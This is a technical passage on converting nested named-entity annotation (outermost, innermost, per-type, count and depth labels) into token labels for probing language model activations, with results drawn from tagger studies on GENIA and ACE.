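Excluding doubtful spans helped much less here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on English, probably because Rozhkov and Loukachevitch excluded only spans that matched a known name and so still treated most inner entities as negative examples. Zhu and colleagues excluded all or nearly all spans inside entities, and their best version kept a random 1% of them as negatives. With one classifier, that version raised F1 on spans inside entities from 9.4% to 54.8% on ACE 2004, from 11.1% to 54.2% on ACE 2005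 and from 10.3% to 41.1% on GENIA. Full annotation gave 87.0%, 85.6% and 55.9%.

The 1% matters because a model trained without negative examples inside entities can predict too many inner names. The task was also easier on ACE than on a corpus of proper names, because pronouns and descriptions such as "the president" get the same label inside a longer phrase as they do alone. What a model learns from outer mentions therefore transfers well to inner ones.

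### What this suggests for probes

These experiments used trained taggers, so applying their results to probes is an inference. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, and training on outermost labels may make inner names harder to read from its activations. A probe leaves the activations unchanged, so the drop to 3.84% might be smaller or might not happen at all.

The outermost labels would still make the probe's result hard to interpret. If the activations for "New South Wales" inside the publisher's name differ clearly from those for the state alone, a place probe can learn to answer "not a place" inside organisation names. It will then score well on outermost test labels, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the inner place. If the activations are similar in both settings, the test will count the probe's correct answers inside organisation names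 as errors.

When the nested annotation exists, the researcher can use it. For a corpus with only outermost labels, such as JNLPBA or CoNLL 2003, the token version of Zhu and colleagues' method would leave some tokens out of the probe's loss, such as every token inside an organisation's name when training a place probe. This carries the same risk as in their experiments, because a probe that is never trained on "University" or "Press" as a negative example may label the whole name as a place. Keeping a small random sample of those tokens as negatives might help, but Zhu and colleagues tested the idea only on spans and fine-tuned models.

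### Two rules called "innermost"

"Innermost labels" could mean the labels produced by either the innermost-span rule or the smallest-covering-span rule. Alex and colleagues used the innermost-span rule, which deletes every span that contains another, to train a tagger on what they called non-containing entities. A simple way to apply the smallest-covering-span rule is to label the tokens one span at a time, from longest to shortest, overwriting any earlier labels.

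The two rules agree when no spans are nested, but they give very different labels for "University of New South Wales Press".

| Rule | University | of | New | South | Wales | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost span | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| Innermost span | O | O | B-GPE | I-GPE | I-GPE | O |
| Smallest covering span | B-ORG | I-ORG | B-GPE | I-GPE | I-GPE | I-ORG |

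The innermost-span rule removes both organisations. "University", "of" and "Press" become negative examples for "organisation", just as the outermost rule makes "New South Wales" a negative example for "place". For a probe of organisation names, the innermost rule's error is worse, because the words that best identify the organisation have the wrong label.

The innermost-span rule can also leave a gap in the middle of a name. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch give the example of a Russian organisation, the Federal Headquarters of the People's Militia, whose name in Russian has four words, "federal", "headquarters", "people's" and "militia". Annotators marked three more organisations inside it: "federal headquarters", "headquarters of the people's militia" and "militia". Only "federal headquarters" and "militia" contain no other span, so the word for "people's" is labelled O, even though two organisation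 spans cover it.

Neither the smallest-covering-span rule nor the outermost rule labels an entity token O, so a probe that tests only for "entity or not" gets identical labels from both. But the smallest-covering-span rule causes problems with types and boundaries. In the table, the state splits the publisher's name into two pieces, leaving "Press" labeled I-ORG directly after a place. This breaks the BIO convention that an I label should continue a span of the same type.

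Strict software ignores this stray label, while lenient software starts a new entity at "Press". Some systems do not use B labels. In *Just Pass Twice* (2026), Ewais, Hashish and Ali merge consecutive entity tokens into a span and begin a new span wherever the type changes. Merging the smallest-covering-span labels this way would produce three entities, "University of", "New South Wales" and "Press", but only "New South Wales" is in the annotation. Changing the label on "Press" to B-ORG would make the file valid, but "Press" alone would still not be an annotated entity. For a token probe, it is simpler to use IO labels and not to reconstruct spans from the output.

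The smallest-covering-span rule can also remove an outer name from the labels completely. An annotator might mark the football club "Bayer Leverkusen" as an organisation that contains a company and a city. The two inner names cover both words, so neither token gets the club's label.

The innermost-span rule keeps slightly more GENIA entities than the outermost rule, because fewer entities contain another entity than are contained in one. Alex and colleagues' tagger also scored a little higher over all GENIA entities when trained on innermost spans (64.62% F1) than on outermost spans (62.72%), although Gu found that each kind of label worked best for the entities it kept. The outermost rule can still label more tokens, because the containers that the innermost-span rule deletes are longer than the entities inside them. In the running example, each rule keeps one of the three spans, but the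 outermost rule labels six tokens as part of an entity and the innermost-span rule labels only three.

### Labels that depend on later words

Most large language models process text from left to right. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write out the mechanism, known as a causal mask. Before the model computes its attention weights, the mask adds −∞ to the score of every later token. The softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so no information can flow backwards from later words. At every layer, the activation at token i is therefore a function of the text up to that point:

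h_i = f(x_1, …, x_i)

Two texts can be identical up to and including "New South Wales", with the next word being "Police" in the first and the name ending there in the second. The activation at "Wales" is the same in both, but its outermost label is organisation in the first, from "New South Wales Police", and place in the second. A probe gives the same output for the same activation, so it will be wrong in at least one of the texts.

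This limits a probe's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the text following a particular opening makes the label ORG. The best a probe can do is output p, and its single best answer is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If a quarter of such openings continue with a word like "Police", no probe can be right more than 75% of the time at "Wales", whichever layer it uses. The same long opening rarely occurs twice in a corpus, so a large probe may memorise its training labels and appear to exceed the limit, but the limit still applies on new text.

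The model may predict what comes next. *Future Lens* (2023) reports attempts to predict upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. For multi-token names, the best method was right 37% to 44% of the time, depending on how far ahead the token was. This was about the same as or slightly worse than its accuracy on text in general. After "a spokesman for New South Wales", a model may well predict "Police". A probe that gives the outermost label at "Wales" more often than chance could be using that prediction, so its success would not show that the model had recognised an organisation's name.

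The problem is smaller when the outer name starts with words that indicate its type. In "University of New South Wales Press", "University of" comes before the state, so the activation at "Wales" can reflect that it is part of an organisation's name. The problem is worst for names that start with the inner one, like "IL-2 promoter", which are common in GENIA.

Later context matters for flat names too. Ewais and colleagues give the example "Paris released a new album", where the person's name looks like a city until the later words appear. They trained small additions to a language model with 4 billion parameters and compared giving it each text once with giving it the text twice in a row, so that every token in the second copy comes after the whole sentence. Average F1 over seven flat test sets was 55.7% with one copy and 70.9% with two. That difference includes every benefit of later context,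 not just better handling of nested names.

There are several ways to give a probe the later words, but each one changes the question slightly:

- **Probe a model that reads in both directions**, such as BERT. Its activation at "Wales" can reflect "Police". The result then applies to that model and not to one that reads from left to right.
- **Remove the causal mask.** Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, suspected that the mask was the reason for weak sequence labelling, and removed it in some layers during fine-tuning. Ewais and colleagues warn that removing it without training fails, because the model has never worked that way. After fine-tuning, the researcher is no longer probing the original model.
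- **Repeat the text** and probe only the second copy. This leaves the weights unchanged, but it tests what the model represents once it has already processed the sentence. Kukić and colleagues also argue that models need fine-tuning to make full use of extra copies, so a frozen model may benefit less than theirs did.
- **Probe only the last token of each span.** By then, the model has processed the whole name.

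Popovič and Färber provide the best evidence for using the last token, since they worked with frozen models. Given the correct spans, a probe on each span's last token in GPT-2 XL identified the entity type with 95.46% F1 on CoNLL 2003 and 92.73% on OntoNotes, a larger corpus with more entity types. Both corpora have flat labels.

Using a name's last token does not help when the relevant context comes after the name. Their system labelled "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title", but correctly labelled it as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter".

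An inner and an outer name often end on the same token. For example, "Wales" is the last token of both "New South Wales" and "University of New South Wales". The activation at that token then has two correct types, and the flattening rule determines which one the probe should give.

The innermost rules avoid part of the problem. The next table compares pairs of names that share their opening words, assuming that the text before the names is identical and that annotators marked the state inside the longer names.

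| Token | Name | Outermost | Innermost span | Smallest covering span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | New South Wales | GPE | GPE | GPE |
| Wales | New South Wales Police | ORG | GPE | GPE |
| University | University of the Arts | ORG | ORG | ORG |
| University | University of New South Wales | ORG | O | ORG |

Both innermost rules label "Wales" as a place whether or not "Police" follows. But the innermost-span rule has the same problem with "University", which keeps its label in "University of the Arts", where there is no other name, but loses it when a place comes later. The activation at "University" cannot reflect that difference. Only the smallest-covering-span rule gives consistent labels in all four rows.

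Even the innermost rule depends on what annotators marked. If the guidelines treat names as indivisible, "York" gets ORG in "The New York Times" and GPE in a sentence about the city. No flattening rule can remove the ambiguity of "Paris" or "Harry Potter", because the correct type of the name itself depends on later words.

### Questions each rule can answer

Outermost labels suit questions about complete names. A probe on the last token of each outermost span can test whether the model represents "New South Wales Police" as an organisation by the time it reaches "Police". Outermost labels also work well for types that rarely occur inside other entities, such as diseases in NEREL, and they are necessary for comparing results with published scores on JNLPBA or CoNLL 2003. Outermost labels cannot show whether a model represents places inside organisation names.

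The innermost-span rule suits types whose names seldom contain other names, such as countries. It labels "New South Wales" the same way alone and inside the publisher's name, so a researcher can compare how often a probe detects the state in each setting. Because the labels match, a much lower detection rate inside the publisher's name would be evidence about the activations. The rule suits organisations poorly because it deletes those whose names contain a place name.

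The smallest-covering-span rule lets a researcher test whether the activations follow the most local type, changing from organisation to place at "New" and back at "Press". A left-to-right model has a reasonable chance at this task, since the answer at each word depends less on how the name continues. Because the label allows only one type, the probe cannot output both, so the model may still represent the organisation when the probe correctly outputs "place" at "New".

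## One yes-or-no signal for each entity type

The outermost and innermost rules allow only one label per token, so at "New" in "University of New South Wales Press" a researcher has to give up either the organisation or the place. Type signals remove that choice by treating each entity type separately. If S is the set of annotated spans, the signal for type t at token i is

y_t(i) = 1 if S contains a span (a, b, t) with a ≤ i ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

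Each type's signal starts as a row of zeros, and each span changes its tokens to 1 in the row for its type. The order of the spans doesn't matter, and spans of different types can't overwrite each other. A span can have two types. In the Chilean medical corpus that Rojas and colleagues studied, annotators marked "HTN" (hypertension) as both a disease and an abbreviation, so it gets a 1 in both rows.

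### Training a probe with independent outputs

A probe for type signals has one sigmoid output per type:

p_t(i) = σ(w_t · h_i + b_t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, summed over tokens and types:

−Σ_i Σ_t [ y_t(i) log p_t(i) + (1 − y_t(i)) log(1 − p_t(i)) ]

Each w_t and b_t appears only in the loss terms for its own type. A linear probe with ten outputs is therefore equivalent to ten separate probes, as long as any regularisation also treats the types separately. This no longer holds if the outputs share a hidden layer, because training on one type then changes the features available to the others.

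Entity taggers use the same design. In *Biomedical NER for the Enterprise with Distillated BERN2 and the Kazu Framework* (2022), Yoon, Jackson and colleagues gave their tagger independent sigmoid outputs so that it could label nested entities of different types. *ScienceExamCER* (2019) describes the same change to a tagger for science exam questions. The new loss and the large number of classes made training much slower.

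A softmax over types is wrong here because its probabilities must sum to one even when a token has several types. One workaround is to divide the target probability among the correct labels. Katiyar and Cardie (2018) did this in *Nested Named Entity Recognition Revisited*, for a tagger that predicts several position labels at once. Where two labels were correct, each had a target of 0.5, and at test time the tagger accepted every label above 0.3. In a type probe, this would make the ORG target 1 at "University" but 0.5 at "New", although both words are part of an organisation's name. A low ORG output could then mean weak evidence for an organisation or strong evidence for a place. The threshold also limits the tagger to three labels per decision, since four probabilities above 0.3 would sum to more than one.

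In one of Katiyar and Cardie's examples, the softmax version found the mention "their" but missed "their patients", which starts at the same word. Katiyar and Cardie also tried sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give unlikely labels a probability of exactly zero. It raised F1 from 68.5% to 72.7% on ACE 2004 but made almost no difference on GENIA. Sparsemax outputs also sum to one, so sparsemax would cause the same problem in a type probe.

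Most tokens have a 0 for any given type. If 2% of tokens are in place names, a probe that always predicts 0 has 98% accuracy, so F1 on the positive class is more informative than accuracy.

### An early experiment on proteins and DNA

Gu ran an experiment in 2006 that closely resembles a per-token probe. Gu trained support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, to make a yes-or-no decision about each of GENIA's 490,941 tokens. One set of classifiers detected proteins and another detected DNA. Their input was hand-made features instead of a language model's activations. The features described the spelling, part of speech and structure of the token and of the two words on either side, and marked certain special nouns.

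Gu compared two ways of labelling the training data. Under "outmost labeling", a token is positive if the outermost entity containing it has the target type. Under "inner labeling", it is positive if any entity containing it has the target type. Despite its name, inner labeling is a type signal, not one of the innermost rules. It would mark all six words of the publisher's name as ORG.

The table gives F1 for exact matches, where both boundaries had to be right. Gu's counts are too small to include names without nesting, so the outermost entities here are those that contain another entity.

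| Target | Entities scored | Number | Outermost labels | Type signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | inner | 9,298 | 34.4% | 73.0% |
| Protein | outermost | 2,342 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| DNA | inner | 1,452 | 29.8% | 47.5% |
| DNA | outermost | 1,849 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Within each row, only the training labels differ. For inner proteins, the type signal raised recall from 22.9% to 67.9% and precision from 69.2% to 78.9%. These gains fit the earlier evidence on false negatives.

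The classifiers almost never matched an outermost entity exactly under either labelling, so the choice of labels can't be the main cause of the failures. Gu doesn't explain the result. One likely cause is that the classifiers labelled each token separately, while an exact match requires every token to be right. If each decision were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, a six-token name and its two neighbouring tokens would all be right only 43% of the time. The boundary scores suggest that the classifiers stopped recognising long names partway through. For outermost DNA under the type signal, recall was 55.5% for the left boundary and 7.0% for the right. A probe scored on tokens avoids this problem, but its score can't be compared with a span score.

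The type signal also had a cost. For the left boundaries of outermost proteins, F1 fell from 36.8% to 25.4%, mainly because precision halved.

Proteins gained about 39 points on inner entities and DNA gained about 18. Gu suggests this is because the data has four inner proteins for every outermost one, while inner and outermost DNA entities are roughly equal in number. The same imbalance can distort a probe's score, since a type signal puts inner and outer tokens in one positive class. For example, if 90% of place tokens are outside any organisation's name, and a probe finds 95% of those but only 20% of the place tokens inside organisation names, its overall recall is still 87.5%. Reporting recall separately for the two groups would show that the probe misses most nested place tokens.

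### What type signals hide

If other spans of the same type already cover all of a span's tokens, the signal for that type cannot reveal the covered span, as with the university inside the publisher's name. Based on Alex and colleagues' counts of proteins inside proteins, even a perfect protein signal would therefore miss about a sixth of Gu's inner proteins.

Rojas and colleagues measured how this limits a tagger. They trained a separate BIO tagger for each entity type and counted a nesting as correct only if the taggers found both the inner and the outer entity. The taggers reached 47.8% F1 on GENIA and 59.3% on GermEval, a German corpus, for nesting between different types, but scored zero on both for nesting within a type. Nesting within a type is hard even for models that can represent it, and the best of those reached only 22.9% on GENIA and 23.9% on GermEval.

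The size of the loss depends on the corpus. Same-type nesting makes up about half of the nesting in the GENIA training data that Rojas and colleagues used, but only 11% in GermEval. The Chilean corpus has none, so using one signal per type loses no nested entities there.

Like other IO labels, type signals hide the border between two adjacent entities of the same type. Yoon and colleagues give the example "goldfish Carassius auratus", where a common species name comes directly before a scientific one. Such cases are rare in scientific writing. A tagger, not human annotators, found 102,569 entities in research articles, and only 466 of them (0.5%) had a neighbour that IO labels could not separate from them. When Yoon and colleagues replaced BIO with IO labels, average F1 over 14 benchmark scores rose slightly, from 60.6% to 61.0%. They warn against relying on these results for text with less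 careful punctuation.

The values at a single token don't show which entity the token mainly belongs to. "New" has a 1 for both ORG and GPE because a place is inside an organisation's name. If annotators mark "Emirates Stadium" as a place that contains an airline's name, "Emirates" also has a 1 for both an organisation and a place, but with the nesting reversed. The complete rows show which span is longer, but a token probe classifies one token at a time.

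When a model processes text from left to right, a token's label can depend on words the model hasn't processed yet. Separate type signals solve part of this problem. The GPE signal at "Wales" is 1 whether or not "Police" follows. The ORG signal still changes from 0 to 1 when "Police" follows, so the accuracy limit from the earlier section applies to the organisation probe but not to the place probe.

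### Counting the spans that cover a token

One way to recover same-type nesting is to replace the yes-or-no value with c_t(i), the number of spans of type t that cover token i. The table shows this count for the running example, along with how many spans start at each token and how many end there.

| Signal | University | of | New | South | Wales | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORG, yes or no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
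| ORG, covering spans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ORG, starts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ORG, ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPE, covering spans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPE, starts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPE, ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If an annotator forgets to label the university, the ORG count becomes 1 for every word, so the university is no longer a hidden span. A probe can predict the count by sorting tokens into classes such as 0, 1, and 2 or more.

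The count still doesn't show where one entity ends and the next begins. The row would also be 2 2 2 2 2 1 if the publisher's name contained two adjacent organisations, "University of" and "New South Wales", instead of one. That annotation would be a mistake, but other long names do contain adjacent names of the same type.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues label each word with the number of spans that cover both it and the next word, which solves this problem. For ORG spans alone, the five gaps between words in the publisher's name get the labels 2 2 2 2 1. The version with two adjacent organisations gets 2 1 2 2 1, where the first 1 marks the border between them. The full scheme counts spans of all types together, treats the whole sentence as an extra span, and adds the type of the smallest span covering both words. One-word entities need a separate label because they don't cover any gap. Together,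 these labels are enough to reconstruct any set of nested spans.

A fine-tuned tagger can learn such counts, though less well for deeper nesting. With one version of the scheme on ACE 2004, recall was 87.2% for top-level entities, 85.9% for those nested once and 63.6% for those nested more deeply. On GENIA, recall was 79.8% for top-level entities and 43.5% for those nested once. There is no comparable result for a probe on a frozen model.

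### Marking where spans start and end

Another option is to add two yes-or-no signals per type, one for tokens where a span starts and one for tokens where a span ends. For ORG in the running example, these are enough to identify both spans. The only start is at "University" and the ends are at "Wales" and "Press", so both spans must start at "University".

Yes-or-no signals for where entities start and end are not enough in general to recover every span. Suppose a researcher ignores types and marks the starts and ends of all entities in "University of New South Wales Press". The starts are at "University" and "New", and the ends are at "Wales" and "Press". These marks fit the full annotation of publisher, university and state, but they also fit an annotation without the university, because a yes-or-no start signal doesn't record that two spans start at "University". The same would happen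 with signals for a single type if all three spans had that type.

Matching each start to the nearest end would pair "University" with "Wales" and lose the publisher. Li, Feng and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *A Unified MRC Framework for Named Entity Recognition*, where their tagger predicts yes-or-no starts and ends for each type. They trained a third classifier to predict whether a start and an end belong together. A researcher could train a similar probe on pairs of activations, but its labels would apply to pairs of tokens rather than single tokens.

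For labels on single tokens, the solution is to record how many spans start and end at each one. With types ignored, the running example has starts 2 0 1 0 0 0 and ends 0 0 0 0 2 1. Writing an opening bracket for every start and a closing bracket for every end gives

((University of (New South Wales)) Press)

To recover the spans, read from left to right and keep a stack of the positions of unmatched opening brackets:

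1. At "University", add position 1 to the stack twice.
2. At "New", add position 3.
3. At "Wales", the first closing bracket removes 3 and gives the span 3–5. The second removes a 1 and gives 1–5.
4. At "Press", the last closing bracket removes the other 1 and gives 1–6.

Matching each closing bracket to the most recent unmatched opening bracket always works if no spans cross, because when a span ends, any span that started later has already ended or ends at the same token. Keeping a separate pair of counts for each type also recovers the types.

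*Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings for Dependency Parsing as Tagging* (Ezquerro, Vilares and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure for grammatical links between words. The procedure recovers the links exactly if none of them cross. If spans cross, the brackets still balance, but they can produce the wrong spans. For example, spans 1–3 and 2–4 would come back as 1–4 and 2–3. Predicted brackets may also fail to balance, and Ezquerro and colleagues then ignore the extra ones.

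The start and end counts also explain why the number of covering spans loses borders. The three are related by

c_t(i) = c_t(i − 1) + s_t(i) − e_t(i − 1)

where s_t and e_t are the numbers of starts and ends. If one span ends and another starts at the next token, the two changes cancel and the count stays the same.

Double starts and ends can be hard to predict. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2001 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Déjean, 2001) reports on six systems that divided sentences into clauses, which can also be nested. The best system found 92% of clause starts in the development data when it only had to answer yes or no, but only about 52% of the places where two clauses started together. The systems averaged 21% for double starts, with three finding none, and 33% for double ends. A probe might do much better, because these systems long predate modern language models and clauses are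 not names.

The start count is also a problem for a left-to-right model, which at "University" has not yet processed the later words. Whether one or two organisations start there depends on whether "Press" comes five words later. The end counts suit such a model better because it has already processed the start of a name when it reaches the end, although "Press" might still be part of a longer name such as "Press Club".

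### Correlation between types

Even with separate outputs, a probe may detect types other than its own. Organisation names often contain place names, so evidence that a token belongs to an organisation's name can help predict the place signal. *NEREL* (2021) lists 846 cases in its Russian news corpus of an organisation's name containing the country where it is headquartered, and another 333 with a city.

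Suppose 4,000 of a corpus's 100,000 tokens are in organisation names and 4,200 are in place names, including 1,200 that are in both. A token in an organisation name then has a 30% chance of also being in a place name, compared with about 3% for other tokens. A "place" probe that detected only organisations would therefore score well above chance, with an F1 of about 29%, compared with about 4% for marking 4,000 tokens at random.

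A probe may use this shortcut even when it doesn't need to. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyses a linear probe in an idealised case where a concept's own features are enough to classify every training example correctly. It proves that the probe still puts some weight on other features if they also separate the examples closest to the decision boundary, because a small weight on them widens the margin around those examples. The proof assumes a probe trained for the widest margin, but logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough.

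So even if the activations encode places perfectly, a place probe could give some weight to organisation evidence. For example, this might happen if unfamiliar place names are the hardest positive examples and most of them are inside organisation names.

An experiment on an image model shows how large the effect can be. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "car". For each concept, they then trained a second probe whose only positive examples were images that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probes had never been given a true example of their concept, but they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. Place and organisation probes on a language model may behave differently, but a good score is weak evidence that a probe has isolated the intended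 concept.

Evidence from entity taggers is less direct. *Named Entity Recognition via Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) describes a tagger with a component for sharing information between entity types. Its F1 was higher than an earlier tagger's by 1.24 points on GENIA and by 1.25 points on CoNLL 2003, which has flat labels. The types seem to be informative about each other, but the benefit isn't specific to nesting.

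In the running example, "University", "of" and "Press" belong to an organisation but not to a place. If a place probe scores them much higher than it scores ordinary words outside any name, it may be using organisation evidence. A fairer test compares them with "New", "South" and "Wales". All six words have an ORG signal of 1, so organisation evidence does not help to separate the two groups.

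## One signal for each nesting depth

Depth signals give each nesting level its own row of BIO or IO labels, and a researcher can train a separate probe on each row. This preserves the university in "University of New South Wales Press", which is lost when each entity type has only one signal because the publisher is also an organisation. The results are harder to interpret than those for types because the same level number can mean different things in different names.

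### Counting from the outside and from the inside

Counted from the outside, a span's level is one more than the number of spans that contain it:

out(s) = 1 + (number of spans s′ with s ⊂ s′)

Counted from the inside, a span that contains no other span is at level 1. Any other span is one level higher than the highest span it contains:

in(s) = 1 + (maximum of in(s′) over all spans s′ ⊂ s)

| Signal | University | of | New | South | Wales | Press |
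|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the outside, level 1 | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| From the outside, level 2 | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O |
| From the outside, level 3 | O | O | B-GPE | I-GPE | I-GPE | O |
| From the inside, level 1 | O | O | B-GPE | I-GPE | I-GPE | O |
| From the inside, level 2 | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O |
| From the inside, level 3 | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG |

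Here the two sets of rows are the same in reverse order, because the three spans sit one inside the next. In *Nested Named Entity Recognition via Explicitly Excluding the Influence of the Best Path*, Wang, Shindo and colleagues (2021) give an example where reversing the order doesn't work. The phrase "Former Hogwarts headmaster Albus Dumbledore" has six spans:

| Span | Type | Level from the outside | Level from the inside |
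|---|---|---|---|
| Former Hogwarts headmaster Albus Dumbledore | person | 1 | 4 |
| Former Hogwarts headmaster | role | 2 | 3 |
| Hogwarts headmaster | role | 3 | 2 |
| Hogwarts | organisation | 4 | 1 |
| headmaster | role | 4 | 1 |
| Albus Dumbledore | person | 2 | 1 |

"Albus Dumbledore" shares a level with "Former Hogwarts headmaster" in one count and with "Hogwarts" in the other.

Either set of BIO rows preserves every span if no spans cross or coincide. A container always has a different level from the spans inside it, so two spans at the same level can't share tokens. IO rows still merge neighbouring spans of the same type.

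The labels need as many rows as the deepest nesting requires. *DAN+* (Plank, Jensen and van der Goot, 2021) describes a Danish corpus whose guidelines allow only two levels. "Australian Open" could be both an event and an organisation, and it contains "Australian", an adjective derived from a place name. The annotators keep the event and the adjective but drop the organisation, so no flattening method can recover the organisation label.

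### What a level number means

Counting from the outside makes the level of "New South Wales" depend on the words around it. The state is at level 1 when its name stands alone, level 2 in "University of New South Wales" and level 3 in the publisher's name. Counting from the inside keeps the state at level 1 but puts organisations at different levels. An organisation with a plain name, such as "Reuters", is at level 1, the university is at level 2 and the publisher is at level 3.

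A probe for "level 1" therefore doesn't test for one consistent kind of entity. The level-1 labels match those of the outermost rule when levels are counted from the outside, and those of the innermost-span rule when counted from the inside, so they have the same false negatives as the matching rule.

Every entity at level 2 or above is inside another entity if levels are counted from the outside, and contains another entity if they are counted from the inside. Entities with no nesting go into level 1 either way, but the entities they share it with depend on the direction of counting, and this can be the main practical difference between the two counts. In an example from Alex and colleagues, "mice" stands alone in the same abstract as "tumor necrosis factor-alpha (TNF-alpha) messenger RNA levels". Counting from the inside puts "mice" in level 1 with the two protein names, while counting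 from the outside puts it there with the whole long phrase.

Counting from the inside also suits a model that processes text from left to right. By the last token of a span, the model has processed everything the span contains, so no later word can change its level counted from the inside. A later word can still change its level counted from the outside. For example, "New South Wales" moves from level 1 to level 2 if the next word is "Police".

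Shibuya and Hovy (2019), in *Nested Named Entity Recognition via Second-best Sequence Learning and Decoding*, count levels in a third way, separately for each entity type. In the running example, this puts the publisher at ORG level 1, the university at ORG level 2 and the state at GPE level 1, the same level the state would have if it stood alone. With IO labels, the level-1 row for a type is identical to its type signal, and the level-2 row marks tokens covered by at least two spans of that type. This method recovers the university's span and keeps the state at level 1, but the university would be at level 1 in a sentence that didn't mention its press.

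How levels are counted changes how many examples each level has. Of the 47,027 mentions in the usual GENIA training data, Shibuya and Hovy's method puts 2,393 (5.1%) at level 2. *Effect of depth order on iterative nested named entity recognition models* (Wajsbürt, Taillé and Tannier, 2021) counts the same mentions from the inside, with all types together, and finds 3,959 (8.4%) at level 2. Two papers that report a "level 2" score on GENIA may therefore have tested different entities.

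### The O label at level 2

In a level-2 row counted from the outside, O covers three kinds of token:

- ordinary words outside every entity
- words in entities that contain no other entity
- words such as "Press" that belong to an outer entity but not to the one inside it

Ordinary words are usually the largest group by far, and a probe can separate them from level-2 tokens without any information about nesting.

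Suppose a corpus has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in an entity and 100 of those are also in a level-2 entity. Accuracy is uninformative with so few positive tokens, but another common measure can mislead too. AUC is the probability that a random positive token scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Take a probe that gives one score to every token in an entity and a lower score to every other token. It beats the 9,000 ordinary words and ties with the 900 remaining entity tokens, so its AUC is

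(9,000 + 450) / 9,900 = 95.5%

This probe can't distinguish nested tokens from other entity tokens. Its AUC on the 1,000 tokens inside entities is 50%, which is chance.

Researchers should report level-2 results on the tokens that have an entity label at level 1. Training on only those tokens also helps, because the probe then has to learn what separates the nested tokens from the rest. The same applies at level 3, using the tokens that have a label at level 2.

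If we count levels from the inside, the comparison should instead be restricted to the tokens that at least one span covers, because an O at one level doesn't mean that the higher levels are O too. For example, "Press" is O at levels 1 and 2 but ORG at level 3.

### A comparison on biomedical text

Alex and colleagues compared several ways to convert nested annotation into token labels. They used the same tagger throughout, a statistical model with hand-made features such as spelling and part of speech. They tested three methods that keep more than one level:

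- **Layering** trains one tagger per nesting level, which meant four for GENIA, and pools their predictions.
- **Cascading** trains one tagger per entity type or group of types. Later taggers can use the predictions of earlier ones.
- **Joined labels** need only one tagger, which predicts the BIO labels of all levels as a single class.

They used five-fold cross-validation on GENIA and on their protein-interaction papers. They counted a prediction as correct only if both its boundaries and its type were right. The scores cover entities at all levels, even for taggers trained on only one level.

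| Training labels | F1 on GENIA | F1 on protein interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost spans only | 62.72% | 69.18% |
| Innermost spans only | 64.62% | 70.07% |
| Layering from the outside | 67.02% | 70.21% |
| Layering from the inside | 67.62% | 70.44% |
| Joined labels | 67.82% | 70.37% |
| Cascading, one tagger per type | 67.88% | 70.42% |

On GENIA, every method that used several levels beat both methods that used one. A tagger that finds only outermost entities can reach at most 81.4% recall there, and one that finds only innermost entities can reach at most 83.1%. Removing those limits raised F1 by only about three points over the innermost tagger. On the protein-interaction papers, which have less nesting, the gain was under half a point.

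The ranking of the top methods is a poor measure of how well each one handles nesting. Cascading has the highest GENIA score in the table, but it can't find an entity inside another of the same type. The five same-type patterns among GENIA's most common nestings account for 2,879 cases, or about 3% of all entities. The best cascade missed about a third of all entities, so this limit had little effect on its score. A researcher who wants to study proteins inside proteins would need a different method.

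The scores are out of date. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists trained taggers with F1 between 80.3% and 83.8% on GENIA, although most recent work uses fewer entity types than Alex and colleagues did. Their comparison is still useful for probing because layering closely resembles a set of separate probes. In layering, each tagger had its own labels and no access to the predictions for other levels.

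### Evidence for starting from the inside

In Alex and colleagues' experiment, layering from the inside scored 0.6 points higher on GENIA than layering from the outside. Wang and colleagues found a larger difference with a neural tagger on ACE 2004. They tried three versions of the tagger's scoring function and averaged four runs of each.

| Scoring function | Outermost first | Innermost first |
|---|---|---|
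| Naive | 77.80% | 79.38% |
| Max | 77.04% | 79.92% |
| Log-sum-exp | 77.70% | 80.08% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mixture of entities at each level. Some long entities contain no other entities, so counting from the outside can put them at the same level as much shorter ones. If they are right, the same problem should affect linear probes, which have only one set of weights per label to separate everything at a level from everything else.

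Wajsbürt and colleagues also found an advantage on GENIA, where their tagger scored 76.66% F1 going from short entities to long ones and 75.77% in the opposite order. On French clinical texts, the two orders were closer, at 71.20% and 70.82%. They suggest that short entities are often easier, and that a tagger can learn to build longer entities from them. That explanation doesn't apply to separate probes, because their tagger receives its earlier predictions as input, while a probe for level 2 receives only the activations.

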